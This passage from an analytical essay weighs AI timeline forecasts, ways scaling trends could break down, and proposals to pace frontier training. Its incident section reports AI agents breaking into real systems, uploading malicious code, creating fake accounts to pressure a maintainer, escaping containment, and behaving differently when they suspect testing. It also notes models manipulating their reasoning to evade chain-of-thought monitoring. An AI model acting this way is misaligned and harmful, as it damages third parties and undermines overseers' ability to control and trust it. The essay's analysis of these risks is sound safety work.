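Lifland's date moved about two years later and then more than four years earlier, even though the last milestone is harder than the one before. Revisions in both directions are a good sign, since forecasters who always move the same way should have moved further the first time. But the size of these revisions suggests that the date is uncertain by several years.

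The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the spring revision. In response to measurements, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which brings a milestone eight doublings away forward by a year. He also revised his judgment of what an automated coder would need, cutting the required time horizon at 80% reliability from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that saves about another six months.

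A working year is about 2,000 hours. That exceeds both ranges for early 2028, even though those ranges are for 50% reliability, an easier standard. Kokotajlo's date of mid-2028 therefore depended on the recent, faster trend continuing or steepening.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that extrapolating the time horizon had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and they use revenue as a check.

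The same group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the first year of its scenario with events and found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, the group had raised this estimate to about 75%. AI 2027, the most famous forecast of fast progress, was therefore too fast, unlike most of the forecasts in this section, which were too slow.

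METR then assessed Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if METR is right, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

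These odds leave a lot of room for error, more than Cotra's 2020 report did. But the evidence behind the change is thin. METR estimates an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times and attributes 80% of it to AI, which puts AI's contribution between 0.24 and 1.6 times the old pace, nearly a sevenfold range. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, stresses that METR introduced the 80% with the words "We guess".

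Other forecasters revised their forecasts at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others remain sceptical. The agreement among those who revised their forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it is a response to the same METR report.

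## Which breakdowns would undercut the premise

A breakdown in a scaling trend can delay dangerous abilities or prevent them altogether, and at first the two look much the same.

### A delay and a ceiling

Suppose some dangerous ability requires an ECI score 28 points above today's best. Nobody knows the real gap for any such ability, so the number is only an illustration. It is slightly more than the 25 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 Pro, the record holders of June 2024 and December 2025. AI would close the gap in two years at 14 points a year, or in four years at half that pace. If scores levelled off before rising 28 points, AI would never close it.

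The table compares these cases. In the last column, the gain after t years is 20(1 − e^(−0.7t)) points, which initially grows at a rate of 14 points a year and levels off at 20 points.

| Years from now | 14 points a year | 7 points a year | Ceiling at 20 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14 | 7 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 28 | 14 | 15.1 |
| 3 | 42 | 21 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 56 | 28 | 18.8 |

After two years, the last two columns differ by about one point, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. But the ability arrives two years later in one case and never in the other. The difference becomes obvious only in the fourth year.

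OpenAI's pretraining loss shows how easily people can mistake a delay for a limit. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cited growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". OpenAI's loss barely moved for the rest of that year, but then began to fall about seven times as fast as before.

A stall should still change people's minds somewhat. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has reached a ceiling, and a 20% chance of a year with no progress if it hasn't. After such a year, the chance of a ceiling rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36%. That is a big change, but a temporary stall is still more likely.

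### Where the chain could break

| Breakdown | What people would see | Eventual claim | Dated claim | Specific claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input growth slows | Spending, chip supply or research output levels off | Stands | Date moves back | Stands |
| Loss stops falling with compute | A larger, well-tuned model misses its predicted loss | Stands if another method works | Date moves back, perhaps a long way | Loses its best-tested link |
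| Loss falls but abilities don't follow | A better pretrained model is no more able after the same RL | Stands if another method works | Fails if RL stalls too | Fails where it relies on loss |
| Gains stay confined to checkable tasks | Scores rise while judgement and planning do not | Covers fewer dangers | Covers fewer dangers | Holds only where good tests exist |
| Agreement or law stops research | Companies stop training more capable models | Its condition no longer holds | Its condition no longer holds | Nobody needs it during the halt |

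Input growth is the trend most likely to slow, and the supply of chips is already growing more slowly than in 2023. But a slowdown would only delay progress, because the relation between compute and loss would still hold for anyone who bought the compute later.

There is no sign that loss has stopped falling. Raschka reads OpenAI's figures as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued. The figures are plotted against dates, so they don't directly test how loss changes with compute. But they do rule out a floor near 0.90, where the loss had seemed stuck, because GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761.

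If pretraining did stop improving, Ivanov's study of open-weight models suggests that progress would continue at roughly 52% of the usual pace (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). At that pace, the 28-point gap would represent 3.8 years of progress instead of two, with a range from 2.7 to 5.7. The 52% figure could change if later training became the only way to improve. It might fall if RL reached the limit of what it can add to a fixed pretrained model, or rise if companies moved all their researchers to RL.

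In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems. If so, even a permanent stop in pretraining would cause only a short delay.

There is no sign that abilities have stopped following loss either. To detect this breakdown, a company would have to give two pretrained models with different losses the same RL and find no difference in ability afterwards. No company has published that comparison.

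The evidence is strongest for the fourth breakdown, in which gains stay confined to tasks that a program can check. Pachocki (2026) accepts in *An Alien Mind* that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others, and Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test that RL training has not focused on. A lasting gap between these abilities and others would count against the kind of takeover Carlsmith describes, which requires AI that makes plans and understands what power would bring it.

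This breakdown would weaken the case for AI taking over by itself much more than the case for people causing a catastrophe with AI. Pachocki argues that AI doesn't have to match every human ability to be very dangerous, and "just needs to surpass enough of them". People can also supply what the AI lacks. A group that already has a plan and the patience to carry it out may only need the AI to be a very good hacker.

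### What a stall today would leave in place

Several incidents in 2026 show what AI models can already do. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, but concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

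The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a test in July with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model did not attack less often. Asked separately, the model often said attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so it isn't clear how they would behave outside a test.

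OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), California's attorney general has sued the company, alleging that hundreds of agents escaped containment and kept up the attack for over two days. The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times in testing.

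"Lost control" here means that agents did things their operators had not authorised, for hours or days. In arguments for catastrophe, it means that people permanently lose the ability to stop or correct AI systems. None of these incidents came close to that. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI cut off the research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. To escape human control permanently, an AI would have to keep running where people could not shut it down, get more computing power, and withstand a determined response from companies and governments.

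The incidents show that serious harm doesn't depend on further scaling. If progress stopped today, existing models could still break into computer systems, and criminals could use models that were stolen or openly available. Distillation and falling prices would continue to spread these abilities. People would also keep building better tools around the models and would probably find new uses for them.

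A stall would reduce some dangers, though. Defenders could use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, and they would no longer face a stronger attacker every few months. Pachocki's strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI, and a stall everywhere would remove much of that need. Researchers would also have time to study models that stayed the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had learned, and restored limited access. That approach works best when the next model isn't much more capable than the last.

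So the argument that AI can do serious damage doesn't depend on the arrival premise, but the argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity does, unless today's models are far more capable than anyone has shown.

### Limits that people choose

A ban on AI research would not refute the eventual claim, which applies only if research continues. It could still prevent the catastrophe, but only for as long as people kept to it. An agreement would have to be permanent to cap AI capabilities, since a three-year one would only delay them.

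Pachocki has made one of the most concrete proposals for a limit. He wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross the first one until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. He reports that this is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

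He has not given a number for the first limit, but he expects transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace since February 2026, OpenAI would get from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 to that range in five or six months. At its earlier pace, that would have taken about three to four years. An unreleased OpenAI model already has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz notes, so a limit at 0.70 could matter very soon.

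Kaplan welcomed the idea but raised three objections, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out:

- Loss doesn't register gains from RL. A limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.
- A company could adjust its training so that the measured loss got worse without making the model any weaker.
- Companies would put more effort into RL, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against people's intentions.

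Kaplan has some evidence for the last objection. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments and found signs that flawed environments contributed to some of the recent incidents. He would track three other things alongside loss: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. His proposal also includes independent testers and evaluators who work inside the companies. The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI's essays on the subject mention no outside checks.

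Losses per token are also not directly comparable between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. If one company's models use 30% more tokens than another's for the same text and predict the whole text equally well, their loss per token would be about 0.58 when the other's is 0.76. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set.

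Larsen's team worries more about progress that builds up unused while the limit is in force. Suppose companies keep to a loss limit for a year while their methods improve threefold and the compute available to them grows fourfold. The first model trained after the limit ends could use 12 times the effective compute of the last one before it. Its reducible loss would be about 36% lower by the refitted Chinchilla formula, so a year's progress would arrive in one step. The team still supports the proposal, because the time gained would be useful and people could lift the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict research on better pretraining methods too. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, prefers caps on compute to limits on how capable a model may be.

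Caps on compute also have weaknesses. Caputo warned that most planned laws on advanced AI assumed that models become more capable through larger pretraining runs. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training can all add ability that a simple count of training compute doesn't reflect. A law aimed at one route could therefore move progress to another without slowing it much. To stop progress, a law would have to cover research and large-scale computing more broadly.

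Companies have already slowed themselves down a little. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company had paused RL on its newest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned RL run. The company also introduced monitoring that uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. Even if OpenAI monitored all its computing this way, the extra compute would cancel only about seven weeks of growth, assuming compute grows fourfold a year. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra three months after the announcement.

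In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. At a rate of 14 ECI points a year, that is about a tenth of a point. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and all work at other companies would continue.

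If one company stops alone, the main effect is that it loses its place. Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses on automating AI research because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He does not think that greatly speeding up the research is the right choice for the field, and he calls for safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he also signed an open letter in July asking the US government to pace AI development.

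Chip makers kept to a fast schedule partly because each believed the others would, and AI companies might keep to a slow one for the same reason. But a slow schedule would need much better checks on compliance, because an AI company could profit by secretly breaking a limit, whereas chip makers profited from keeping pace.

People can therefore end a trend that depends on their choices, which is a reason to doubt that present trends will continue. But it is a poor reason for complacency, because governments are most likely to stop AI research if they believe it will soon become dangerous. If they relax because they expect someone to stop it, it becomes less likely that anyone will.

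### Three replies to a stall

Carlsmith would reply that human brains prove such abilities are possible. This is a good argument against a permanent ceiling below human level, because a brain is a physical system. But it doesn't show when AI might reach that level or which method would work. Birds showed that flight was possible long before the first aeroplane flew in 1903. The argument also proves less than some people want, since no human has ever been able to overpower everyone else. Getting from human ability to catastrophic ability requires the further assumption that computers could run many copies of such a mind, or run it much faster, which is plausible but which brains don't demonstrate.

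Another reply is that a new method would replace a stalled one. RL recently did this for OpenAI, keeping its models improving while their pretraining loss was flat for years. The reply supports the eventual claim well, because researchers would have unlimited time to find the next method. It supports the dated claim less well, because the next method might not arrive in time. RL was ready when OpenAI needed it, but aircraft have gone fifty years without an engine that could beat the SR-71's record. New methods also can't help much with a shortage of money or chips, since all the known ones need both.

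Unreliable trends can also break by speeding up. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that when the doubling time fell from seven months to about 3.5, growth in the time horizon rose from 3.3-fold to about tenfold a year. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that this might be a one-time effect of RL catching up with pretraining in scale, which would bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year. The faster pace was continuing in November 2026, which is evidence against the effect ending early, though it could still fade.

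Anyone who distrusts the trend because it could slow down should therefore allow that it could also speed up. The two errors shift the date by different amounts. If the steady trend would close a 28-point gap in two years, doubling the pace brings the ability one year closer, and no speed-up can bring it more than two years closer. Halving the pace delays it by two years, and a ceiling could delay it indefinitely. Uncertainty about the trend therefore lengthens the average wait, but it also makes an early arrival more likely. If the pace is equally likely to double, stay the same or halve, the ability has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, which the steady trend would have ruled out.

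### How confident a conclusion can be

If a conclusion needs a premise, the conclusion can't be more probable than the premise. In symbols,

P(conclusion) = P(premise) × P(conclusion, given the premise),

and the last factor is at most 1. Someone who is 70% sure that dangerous AI will arrive can be at most 70% sure that its arrival will cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's 65% for arrival and 5% for catastrophe show how far below the limit a conclusion can fall.

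The limit applies only to catastrophe scenarios that depend on the premise. If existing models also pose a 2% chance of catastrophe, doubts about future scaling don't reduce that chance.

The limit can be high for the claim that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe. An engineer who accepts the argument from brains and expects research to continue for centuries might reasonably put it at 95%. But to be 95% sure of the catastrophe, the engineer would have to be certain about every later step. Yudkowsky and Soares partly avoid this limit because their title begins with "if". A person could be certain that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence and still doubt that anyone will build it, but that doubt would limit their confidence in a prediction that everyone will die.

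The dated claim can never be more probable than the eventual one, since AI that arrives by 2030 has also arrived eventually. How much less probable it is depends on how likely the breakdowns are to happen together. Suppose that pretraining and RL each have a 30% chance of stalling within five years, and that either could keep progress going alone. If the stalls are independent, there is a 9% chance that both happen and a 91% chance that progress continues. If they always happen together, for instance because the money runs out, the chance that progress continues is 70%. Both methods depend on the same chips and investors, so on these assumptions the true figure should be somewhere between the two. Progress must also be fast enough for the AI to arrive by 2030, which lowers the probability further. A prediction of AI catastrophe by 2030 can't be more probable than the arrival of that AI by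 then.

Few conclusions about catastrophe need the specific claim, but some safety plans do. If a company plans to train ever larger models and add strong safeguards just before the point where it predicts they will become dangerous, the plan will work as intended only if that prediction is right. A company that tests its models throughout training and stops when it finds a dangerous ability doesn't need to predict that point, but it does need tests that the models can't recognise or evade.
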